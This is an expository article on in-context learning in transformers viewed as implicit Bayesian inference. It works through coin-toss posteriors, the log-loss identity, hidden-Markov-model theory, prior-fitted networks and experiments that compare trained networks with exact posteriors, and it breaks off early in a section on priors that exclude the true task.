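# In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, and what happens on tasks outside pretraining

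## Learning a task from a prompt, and the terms of Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its input, with no change to the network's weights. A large language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will usually supply the fourth translation. Much smaller networks trained only on coin tosses or points on a line can also learn in context, and much of the theory of in-context learning is based on these small cases.

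A common explanation of in-context learning is that the network does something close to Bayesian inference. The tasks in its training data act as prior expectations, and the prompt supplies evidence about which task it presents. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a posterior over pretraining tasks cannot select a task that training never covered, because its pretraining probability is zero. Some trained networks nevertheless solve such tasks.

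### What a transformer does with a prompt

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens as input. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and heads and tails in a coin experiment. At each position, the transformer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In experiments where the targets are numbers, it outputs a single numerical estimate instead.

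The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, an operation that moves information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. For each position, it takes the dot product of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, compares this to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts at a point by averaging nearby data, but in attention, training determines what counts as near. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A mask hides later tokens, so one pass over a hundred tosses produces a hundred forecasts,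 each based on one more toss than the previous forecast.

The weights are the numbers that fix all these computations, and pretraining sets them. It starts from random weights, checks how much probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and nudges the weights to raise it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the version used in controlled experiments as a loop of four steps:

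1. Clear the network's memory of the previous sequence.
2. Draw a task at random from a distribution of tasks.
3. Generate one or more sequences from that task.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error on those sequences.

The network never receives a label saying which task produced a sequence. Training on ordinary text has no explicit loop of sampling a task and then a sequence from it, but Genewein and colleagues regard language models as going through this loop implicitly, on samples from an unknown and very rich distribution of sources.

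After pretraining, the network's weights are fixed. It "learns" from a prompt only in the sense that the prompt changes its activations, the intermediate vectors inside the network, and therefore its forecast. For example, three heads and a tail produce different activations at the last position, and so a different forecast, than three tails and a head.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) defines in-context learning formally. A model in-context learns a class of functions up to error η if, for every small ε, there is a prompt length beyond which its expected loss is at most η + ε. The term η allows for error that remains because the model is too simple or cannot express the true rule. The expectation is taken over functions drawn from a stated distribution, so meeting the criterion does not guarantee success on functions that the distribution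 never produces.

### Two coins and a posterior

A task is the hidden rule or source behind one sequence. For a coin, it is the bias, the probability of heads. As *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) explains, coins are a common test case because researchers can compute every Bayesian quantity for them, whereas nobody knows the true posterior for question answering or ordinary text.

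Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small transformer on sequences of coin tosses. For each sequence, they picked a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the prior is one half for each bias. Suppose the prompt is heads, heads, heads, tails. The likelihood of a bias is the probability that a coin with that bias would produce exactly these tosses. Multiplying each bias's prior by its likelihood, and rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the posterior.

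| | Bias 0.2 | Bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of three heads and a tail | 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0032 | 0.0512 |
| Posterior | 0.06 | 0.94 |

A Bayesian forecasts the next toss by averaging the two coins' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than using only the likelier coin's prediction. The probability of heads is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. This average is called the posterior predictive. If θ is the task and x is the prompt, the posterior P(θ | x) is proportional to P(x | θ) P(θ), and the posterior predictive is the sum over θ of P(next token | θ, x) P(θ | x).

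The order of the tosses does not matter here. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so three heads and a tail give odds of 16 to 1. A long run of heads moves the forecast towards 0.8 but never above it.

Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Under this uniform prior, the sum becomes an integral, and the posterior predictive probability of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. Three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or about 0.67. Both forecasts are calculated correctly from the same tosses, but they differ by almost a tenth because the priors differ. Calling a predictor "Bayes-optimal" therefore means little without naming the task distribution that serves as its prior.

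The support of a distribution is the set of tasks to which it gives positive probability or density. The support of the two-coin prior is two points, and the support of the uniform prior is the whole interval. The definition includes density because any exact bias, such as 0.37, has probability zero under the uniform prior. Its density is positive, so it counts as supported. Genewein and colleagues likewise do not consider a bias a substantially new task just because it never came up during training on uniformly random coins.

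### Log loss, KL divergence and regret

Forecasts can be compared by their log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the fifth toss comes up heads, which is more likely under both forecasts, the two-coin forecast of 0.76 has a loss of 0.39 bits and the uniform-prior forecast of 0.67 has a loss of 0.58 bits. If it comes up tails, the more confident two-coin forecast has the larger loss, 2.09 bits compared with 1.58.

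If the coin's true bias is 0.8, even a forecast of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.722 bits, because the toss is random. KL divergence measures a forecast's average loss beyond that unavoidable amount. For true probabilities P and forecast Q, it is the sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is 0.005 bits for the two-coin forecast and 0.063 bits for the uniform-prior forecast.

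Regret is a predictor's loss minus the loss of a stated reference, which here is a predictor that uses the true bias of 0.8. Over the four tosses of the prompt, the reference loses 3.29 bits, the two-coin predictor 4.20 and the uniform-prior predictor 4.32, so the latter two have regrets of 0.91 and 1.03 bits. The gap between their regrets widens over longer sequences. The two-coin predictor's total regret can never exceed one bit, because it always gives the tosses at least half the probability that the true coin gives them. The uniform-prior predictor spreads its prior over every bias from 0 to 1, and its expected regret keeps growing, by about half a bit each time the sequence doubles in length.

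These quantities make it possible to test whether the network acts like a Bayesian. Feder and Urbanke tested both of their transformers on the same sequences from coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the loss of the transformer trained on two coins was 2.293 bits lower than that of the one trained on all biases. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which agrees well within the sampling error of 0.015. A generic head-counting rule would not produce this difference, so the networks, with two layers and about 117,000 weights each, had learned their particular priors. Training on log loss favors this result because no predictor has a lower expected loss than the exact Bayesian one on sequences drawn from its prior. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior internally.

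### Three ways for a task to be new

In those tests, the true coin was always one the prior allowed. "Outside pretraining" can mean several things, and experiments described with this phrase often test different ones.

The mildest case is a new task drawn from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied linear regression, where each target y is a weighted sum of the input numbers x plus some noise, and the task is the vector of weights w. They drew a finite list of these vectors from a Gaussian distribution, pretrained only on tasks from that list, and tested on fresh vectors from the same Gaussian. A fresh vector is virtually certain to match none on the list. Whether it counts as new depends on the prior, because it has zero probability under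 a prior confined to the list but is an ordinary draw from the Gaussian. The coin version would be to train on fifty biases picked at random between 0 and 1 and test on a fifty-first.

A harder test uses tasks from a region excluded from training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) kept to linear functions but drew their training vectors from a cap on the surface of a sphere, the points within a chosen angle of one pole. They then tested on vectors from the rest of the sphere, which the training distribution could never produce. With coins, this would mean training only on coins that favour tails and then testing on one that favours heads.

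The third case is a new kind of task that no setting of the familiar parameters describes. A network pretrained on linear functions might receive examples from a decision tree. A network pretrained on coin tosses might receive tosses from a source that tends to repeat its previous outcome, so that their order matters. Zhao treats transfer to a new family of tasks and the number of examples a network needs within a familiar family as separate axes of generalization.

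Whether a task falls in an excluded region or is of a new kind depends on how one describes the family. A source that repeats itself is outside the family of coins. But coins are a special case of Markov chains, sources in which each outcome may depend on the one before, and within that larger family the repeating source is only in a region that training left out. In a controlled experiment, the researcher chooses the family and can say which description applies. This is much harder for large language models, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has an explicit account of the pretraining distribution.

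### Changes that leave the task familiar

A test can also differ from pretraining without posing a new task, most simply by changing how often each task occurs. If nine in ten test prompts use the 0.2 coin, a prior of one half for that coin is wrong, but it rules out no coin, so a few more tosses correct the error. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly concludes that, for linear regression with Gaussian tasks, a shift in the task distribution mainly hurts predictions from short prompts, and its effect shrinks as examples accumulate.

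In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) bound the extra error under a changed task distribution by a term that grows with the Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the training one. This distance is roughly the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it must move. A task just outside the support of the training distribution is close by this measure, even though an exact Bayesian prior assigns it zero probability.

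A simple network can fail when the inputs shift, even if the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of simplified attention, trained on linear regression. This layer can average the products of inputs and targets over the prompt. When each input is a single number, that average is close to the task w times the variance of the inputs. The network therefore has to divide out the variance, but it can do so only with a correction fixed in its weights during training. If the inputs double in size at test time, their variance quadruples, and the network's estimate of w comes out roughly four times too large, even if w was common in training. Zhang and colleagues found larger, nonlinear transformers more robust, especially after training on varied input distributions. Robustness also depends on the kind of shift. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress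 Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), Garg and colleagues saw little harm when the inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace, but worse performance when the inputs had a strongly skewed spread in more than ten dimensions. A failure on new tasks is therefore hard to interpret if the experimenter also changed the inputs.

A prompt can also use unfamiliar wording for a familiar task, such as writing a reply. Tong and colleagues give the example of an Indian English speaker who asks a model to "revert" with some numbers, meaning "reply", but in the model's coding data the word mostly means "undo".

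### Old hypotheses, a general method, or failure

Suppose a network pretrained on a finite list of regression vectors receives a prompt of examples generated from a vector that is not on the list. It might answer with whichever listed vector, or blend of them, fits the examples best. It might use a more general method that estimates the vector from the examples, whether or not training included it. Or it might do neither, and make poor predictions however many examples the prompt holds. Very short prompts are not enough to distinguish these outcomes because, as Zhao observes, many rules agree on a handful of examples and disagree on the next query.

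The general method may itself be Bayesian. Ridge regression, a standard way of estimating w that pulls the estimate towards zero, is the Bayes-optimal predictor when the prior is a Gaussian over all vectors. Raventós and colleagues could therefore test whether the trained network predicts like the optimal estimator for the tasks on its list or like the optimal estimator for the whole distribution that the list came from.

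## Why pretraining on many tasks yields a Bayesian predictor

The forecast with the lowest possible average loss is the posterior predictive, with the pretraining task distribution as its prior. This follows from an identity about log loss that takes a few lines to derive, and it holds even though nothing in the pretraining loop refers to a prior or a posterior.

### The loss identity

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 sequences of tosses, half from a coin of bias 0.2 and half from a coin of bias 0.8. About 544 of them begin with heads, heads, heads, tails: 512 from the 0.8 coin and 32 from the 0.2 coin. The network receives no label for the coin, so it has to give all 544 the same forecast. The next toss is heads in about 410 of the sequences from the 0.8 coin and about 6 of those from the 0.2 coin, which makes 416 out of 544, or 0.76. This frequency is already an average of the two biases,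 weighted by each coin's posterior probability, so it equals the posterior predictive that Bayes' rule gives for this prompt.

The general case works the same way. Write p(y | x) for the posterior predictive probability that token y follows prompt x, and q(y | x) for the network's forecast. Among training sequences that begin with x, token y comes next with probability p(y | x), so the network's expected log loss at that point is

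−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) splits this into two parts:

−Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)].

The left-hand sum is the posterior predictive's own loss. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's forecast. After the four tosses above, the posterior predictive has an expected loss of 0.787 bits. A network that forecast 0.67, as if every bias were equally likely, would have one of 0.820 bits. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.033 bits.

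Averaging over prompts, in proportion to how often pretraining produces them, gives the loss identity:

expected loss of the network = expected loss of the posterior predictive + expected KL divergence between the two.

Only the last term depends on the network. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two forecasts agree on every prompt that pretraining can produce. A network that perfectly minimizes the pretraining loss is therefore Bayes-optimal for the pretraining task distribution. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves this for networks that predict a label from a set of examples. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) states the result for whole sequences, where minimizing the log loss summed over positions is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the true distribution of sequences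 and the one the network's forecasts imply.

"Optimal" here means optimal on average over the prior. A predictor that always forecasts 0.8 beats the Bayesian predictor on the 0.8 coin and does much worse on the other coin. For this reason, as Feder and Urbanke note, a trained network can have a lower loss than the Bayesian predictor in a test that holds some of the task's parameters fixed.

The identity also determines the minimizer's prior. If a network is trained only on fifty coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform distribution, the prior covers just those fifty biases, not the whole uniform distribution. A network that predicts as if every bias were possible has a higher expected pretraining loss than one that allows only the fifty, and the difference is exactly the expected KL divergence between the two predictors.

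### What the identity leaves open

A network can fall short of the minimum because it is too small to express the posterior predictive, because it overfits the finite set of sequences it was trained on, or because gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, stalls at a worse solution. The identity holds for any predictor, so it does not show whether a particular kind of network will reach the minimum.

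It also constrains the network unevenly across prompts, because each prompt's KL divergence is weighted by how often the prompt occurs in pretraining. The four tosses above begin about one sequence in eighteen, so an error of 0.033 bits there adds 0.0018 bits to the average loss. Twenty tosses that alternate between heads and tails begin about one sequence in ninety million, whichever coin is in use. Even an error of a full bit on that prompt would have almost no effect on training.

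Some prompts never occur in pretraining. For example, if the only training tasks are two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, a prompt with one head and one tail has zero probability under both. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. Müller and colleagues therefore state their optimality result only for inputs on which the posterior predictive is defined. The network still outputs a forecast on an impossible prompt, but the forecast depends on the architecture and the course of training, because the training loss never included such prompts.

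Improbable prompts are normal for language models. People rarely write documents that consist of several unrelated question-and-answer pairs followed by an unanswered question, but this is the usual format for teaching a model a task in its prompt.

### Documents, concepts and prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out to show that a Bayesian predictor can handle such prompts. Their example prompt has "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Wikipedia biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model trained to continue them has to infer that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues proposed that the model makes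 the same kind of inference from the prompt.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models documents with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has an internal state that the reader never sees. At each step, it moves at random to a new state, according to a table of transition probabilities, and the new state emits a token. The table depends on a latent concept θ, which plays the role of the task. Each pretraining document is generated by drawing one concept from a prior and running the corresponding hidden Markov model from start to finish.

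Unlike a pretraining document, a prompt is a series of examples that share one concept θ\* but don't continue from one another. A delimiter such as a line break separates them. After "German", a biography would probably go on to an occupation, but the prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every such jump is improbable under the pretraining distribution, so each one adds misleading evidence about the concept.

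Xie and colleagues assumed that the network has reached the minimum of the pretraining loss and so outputs the posterior predictive. What remains is to work out what that predictor does with a prompt of n examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y is proportional to a sum over concepts (an integral if they form a continuum):

Σ p(y | prompt, θ) · exp(n · rₙ(θ)) · p(θ), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ\*)].

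The exponent rₙ(θ) is the average log likelihood ratio per example between a concept θ and the true one. It is zero for the true concept, so the exponential factor is one. If it converges to a negative number for every other concept, their factors shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and in the limit the sum contains only the true concept's answer.

The proof bounds this exponent. Because the delimiter roughly separates the examples, the likelihood of the prompt is close to a product of one term per example, up to a constant factor for each join. In the limit, the exponent is then at most the error from starts and joins minus the evidence within an example. This gives what Xie and colleagues call the distinguishability condition, for every θ other than θ\*:

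KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε\_start + ε\_delim.

Here k is the number of tokens in an example, and KLⱼ is the expected KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the rival's at token j. The two terms on the right bound the error that the fresh starts and the delimiters can introduce. Suppose the tokens of one example contribute 6 nats of divergence (a nat is like a bit, but uses the natural logarithm) and the error terms total 5. The exponent is then about −1, and after ten examples the rival's weight falls by a factor of about 22,000. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because the left side gains a term for every token while the right side stays fixed.

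Theorem 1 states that, under this condition and the model's other assumptions, the predictor's most probable answer converges to the most probable answer under θ\* as the number of examples goes to infinity. In that limit, no predictor can have a lower error rate. The theorem does not guarantee that the predictor's probabilities are accurate, only that its top answer is the right one under θ\*. Alternatives too similar to θ\* to satisfy the condition may keep their weight, but they also give similar answers. With some further assumptions, Xie and colleagues proved that the excess error in that case shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

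The condition is hard to meet. The term ε\_start is log(1/c), where c is the smallest probability that θ\* gives to any starting state. With 100 hidden states, c is at most 0.01, so this term alone is at least 4.6 nats. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a real prompt may work without meeting it.

Two further assumptions matter more for new tasks. The first requires every transition to be possible under the true concept and every token to be possible from some state, so that no prompt has zero probability. The second, Assumption 4, which Xie and colleagues call well-specification, requires θ\* to belong to the family of concepts from which pretraining drew its documents. The theorem therefore covers prompts of an unfamiliar form about a familiar concept. If θ\* were missing from the family, the sum would have no term for it, and no number of examples could select it.

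Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, relaxed many of this model's assumptions. Their guarantee holds with a finite number of examples, which grows at most polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, even if the network has learned the pretraining distribution only approximately. Instead of hidden Markov models, it allows almost any mixture of tasks in which the text after a line break is nearly independent of the text before it. But the task in the prompt must still be a component of the mixture, and every component must have a prior probability of at least some fixed c, so there can be no more than 1/c components. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting mostly identifies the task rather than learning it.

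### An experiment with five concepts

Xie and colleagues tested their account on a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning). Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities, comparable to Einstein or Gandhi, with one of ten properties, comparable to name or nationality, and a fixed table assigns a token to each pair. Entities change more slowly than properties, as in a biography. Each concept is a transition table for properties. The dataset has 5 concepts and 1,000 training documents, with about 10 million tokens.

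Xie and colleagues trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. The prompts held up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, and the network had to produce the most probable last token of a final, incomplete example. Accuracy generally rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table shows accuracy on prompts with 64 ten-token examples, averaged over five training runs, for vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. The loss column shows loss on documents held out from training, for the 50-token vocabulary.

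| Network | Weights | Pretraining loss (50 tokens) | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

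A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token gives more information about the hidden state. More surprisingly, with 50 tokens, the LSTM had a slightly higher pretraining loss than the two larger transformers but was more than ten percentage points more accurate on prompts. Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer was also more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, although that difference is within the uncertainty of the five runs. The loss identity allows such gaps because prompts made of joined examples are rare in pretraining, so two networks can have nearly equal losses and still make different predictions on those prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because its step-by-step memory resembles a hidden Markov model.

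They then changed the pretraining data to see which parts of it mattered. A 4-layer transformer trained on documents from a single concept did not improve as the prompt gained examples. Neither did one trained on random transitions, which included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no consistent concepts. Both results support the claim that in-context learning here depends on having several concepts to choose between.

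In the final test, in-context learning also failed on prompts from five randomly generated concepts outside the training family. The theory implies that a predictor confined to only five known concepts would fail here, but the result does not show what a network would do after training on thousands. Xie and colleagues suggested one way a language model might generalize beyond its training concepts. If a concept consists of a subject and an operation, such as copying or reordering, a model that has learned the operations separately could apply one to a subject it was never paired with in training.

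The trained networks were also sensitive to details that the main theorem leaves out. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a variant of the dataset with more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompt's distracting structure. An exact Bayesian predictor could show some of the same sensitivity, because the examples in a prompt are not independent under the pretraining distribution.

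### Amortized inference

Müller and colleagues reached the same identity in 2021 for a different purpose. They wanted a fast way to approximate Bayesian predictions that take too much computation to obtain exactly. The usual methods start again for each dataset. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, draws a long series of samples from the posterior, and variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it. Müller and colleagues instead drew many artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hid some of the labels, and trained a transformer to predict them. The loss identity implies that this training pushes the network towards the posterior predictive for that prior. Training is slow, but it happens once, and each new dataset then needs only one pass through the network. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because all later uses share the computation done in training.

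The resulting network is called a Prior-Data Fitted Network (PFN), and PFNs have since become practical tools for small tables of data. In an early test, the prior was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which the exact posterior predictive is known. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In a harder test, the smoothness of the functions was also unknown, and the posterior predictive had no exact formula. The network approximated it more closely than two standard methods did, and ran more than 200 times faster than the quicker of the two.

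### How large the gap can be

An identity about the ideal minimum gives no estimate of how far from it a network trained on finite data will be. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derived such an estimate for regression, where the network outputs a number and its loss is the squared error. The Bayes-optimal prediction is then the posterior mean, the average of the function's value over all functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Deviations from an average cancel out, so the expected squared error of any predictor splits cleanly:

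total risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the posterior mean, and it corresponds to the KL term in the loss identity. The posterior variance measures how uncertain the function's value is given the examples in the prompt. Better pretraining can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

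Their bound on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified transformer that weights all examples in the prompt equally. Suppose pretraining uses N prompts of p examples each, and the network computes m features of every example. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where d is the number of inputs plus one, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction changes with the prompt. More features allow a finer approximation, which shrinks the first term, but they also take more data to fit, which raises the second. Each prompt comes from a newly drawn function, so N is also the number of pretraining tasks, and the last term shrinks only with more of them, however long the prompts are.

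With the best choice of m, the first two terms combine into (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). For one input and α = 1, the exponent is −1/2, so quadrupling the number of training examples halves this part of the bound. For ten inputs, halving it takes about ninety times as many examples. The bound shows that the gap vanishes with enough data, but it is too loose to predict the gap for a particular network.

It also rests on strong assumptions. The inputs and functions must be bounded, the Bayes-optimal prediction must be smooth in the sense above, and training must have found the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent does not guarantee. In the basic setting, the test function must come from the same mixture that generated the pretraining functions. Wakayama and Suzuki also prove a result for changed inputs, but it still requires the distribution of tasks to stay the same.

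When a model is pretrained on a mixture of task types, such as linear and curved functions, part of the posterior variance comes from not knowing which type the prompt uses. This part decays exponentially with the number of examples if each new example favours the true type over every other by at least some fixed amount on average. The rest is no larger than the minimax risk for the true type, which is the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve on functions of that type. A short prompt therefore mainly helps identify the type of function, and a longer one mainly helps estimate the particular function.

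Wakayama and Suzuki ran their experiments with an ordinary transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions for which they could compute the exact posterior mean. The Bayes gap generally fell as either N or p grew. A formula with the product pN and a separate 1/N term explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only N or only p explained 3% or less. They treat this as support for the general trend but not for the exact exponents.

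### Tests against exact posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested small transformers on problems with known posteriors and too many possible tasks to memorize. In one problem, each sequence used a new random code that paired 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes. Given a new symbol, a Bayesian who has seen some of the pairs assigns equal probability to every unused output. The entropy of the transformer's forecasts differed from the Bayesian value by 0.003 bits on average. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so they also measured the KL divergence between the transformer's forecasts and the Bayesian ones, which was about 0.0008 nats for symbols not yet seen.

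In another problem, each sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model, with a header that described the model's probability tables. The network had to revise its estimate of the current state at every step. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 20 steps, but rose to 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. The loss identity does not guarantee accuracy on these longer sequences, because training never included them. *Universal priors* (2026) models predictions on sequences longer than those in training with an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule and so changes how much each observation counts. Its experiments on a statistical estimation problem agreed well with this model.

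Agarwal and colleagues also trained other architectures on the same problems, so the optimal predictor was the same. A plain feed-forward network with about as many weights as the transformer had an error of 1.85 bits on the codes. An LSTM nearly matched the transformer there, with an error of 0.009 bits, but its error on the hidden Markov models was 0.41 bits. This is compatible with the LSTM's success on GINC, because GINC uses five fixed hidden Markov models that a network can store in its weights, whereas here each sequence came from a new one. Results also varied between transformers. A second transformer, trained for the comparison between architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, several hundred times that of the main one.

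In a later experiment, transformers did not reach the optimum. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, arranged 16 symbols in a circle and drew half of their codes from the 16 rotations, which shift every symbol by the same number of places, and the other half from all possible one-to-one codes. After two pairs consistent with one rotation, a Bayesian predictor assigns 94% probability to the rotations, and after three pairs, 99.5%. With the numbers 0 to 15 as symbols, a transformer learned to favour the rotations in roughly this way, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits.

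Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random for every sequence and supplied a header that gave their order around the circle. The Bayesian calculation is the same after relabelling, but the transformer's error was now 1.28 bits. It still failed when they enlarged it from 2.8 million weights to 316 million. A transformer succeeded when the unfamiliar labels stayed the same across sequences, so relabelling alone did not cause the failure. A transformer could also learn to read the header with 100% accuracy when that was its only task, but it reached 18.6% when it then had to do the arithmetic. The Bayesian predictor still minimized the loss, as in the other experiments, but gradient descent did not find it.

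Results of this kind also depend on what the network is compared with. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, used two-layer transformers to classify points as coming from one of two Gaussian distributions, given labelled examples from both. When the distributions differed in spread, the network was right 83.0% of the time, against 84.0% for an ideal classifier. When they differed in their means, the figures were 78.3% and 84.6%. The ideal classifier was given the true parameters of each task, while the network had to infer them from the examples. An exact Bayesian predictor would also have to infer them, so part of the network's shortfall may come from unavoidable uncertainty about the parameters.

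### Matching forecasts without a posterior

A network can match the posterior predictive perfectly without representing a posterior and updating it. For coins with a uniform prior over their biases, the exact forecast depends only on the numbers of tosses and heads, so a network can count both and apply a simple formula without representing a distribution over biases. In the code problem, it only needs to spread the probability evenly over the unused outputs, without keeping a record of the quintillions of codes still possible. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call a network "functionally Bayesian" when its forecasts have the right uncertainty at every position, a definition that concerns its inputs and outputs.

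Different posteriors can produce the same forecast, so a single forecast does not identify the posterior behind it. After three heads and a tail, the two-coin posterior gives a 0.765 probability of heads, as would complete certainty that the bias is 0.765. Aswadi and colleagues make this point with linear regression, where two different priors can lead to posteriors with the same mean but different shapes, which comparing average predictions cannot tell apart.

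Forecasts further ahead can distinguish such cases. The two-coin posterior gives a probability of 0.605 that the next two tosses are both heads, while certainty about a bias of 0.765 gives 0.585. If a network's forecasts were exactly right after every possible prompt, they would determine the probability of every sequence and therefore the implied posterior. Real tests cover only some prompts and leave small errors.

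Aswadi and colleagues therefore estimate the implied posterior from long continuations. They have the network extend the prompt by sampling tosses from its own predictions, then record the proportion of heads in the completed sequence. Over many repetitions, the distribution of these proportions approximates the network's posterior over the bias. Starting from an empty prompt gives its prior. For a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, both distributions were close to the exact ones. The method recovers the prior and posterior implied by the network's behaviour, but doesn't show how the network computes them.

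To learn how a network computes its forecasts, researchers have to look inside it. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained transformers with 4,051 weights on groups of three tokens. One token showed the value of a hidden cause, plus or minus. The other two showed effects that each matched the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 for the matching cause, two that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the network's activations that represented this evidence about the cause. When they altered the activations along that direction, the network's forecasts changed as Bayes' rule predicts. This is stronger evidence for an internal posterior than matching forecasts alone, though it comes from a very small network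 and a simple problem.

The experiment used three sets of tokens, each with its own matching probability. For one set, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld from training every case in which the networks had to predict the cause after seeing both effects. The networks' forecasts on these cases were about ten times further from the exact answer, in KL divergence, than they were overall, but still far better than a random baseline. The loss identity cannot explain this success, because the withheld cases never entered the training loss. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute it to the networks' internal vectors, which were similar for tokens that played the same role in different sets. In their account, this similarity let the networks apply to the third set a way of combining evidence that they had learned on the other two.

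## What a Bayesian predictor does when the true task is missing from its prior

Suppose the only coins in pretraining have biases of 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers, and a prompt then comes from a coin with a bias of 0.6. The prior gives this coin zero probability, so the posterior divides its probability between two false hypotheses. Statisticians call it misspecification, or non-realizability, when the prior excludes the true task.

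### Two wrong coins

Each head adds 2 bits to the log-odds (the base-2 logarithm of the odds) in favour of the 0.8 coin, and each tail subtracts 2 bits. If the true bias is 0.6, the log-odds rise by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 bits per toss on average. After 100 tosses they are about 40 bits, give or take 20. At 40 bits the odds are a trillion to one, so the forecast settles at 0.8.

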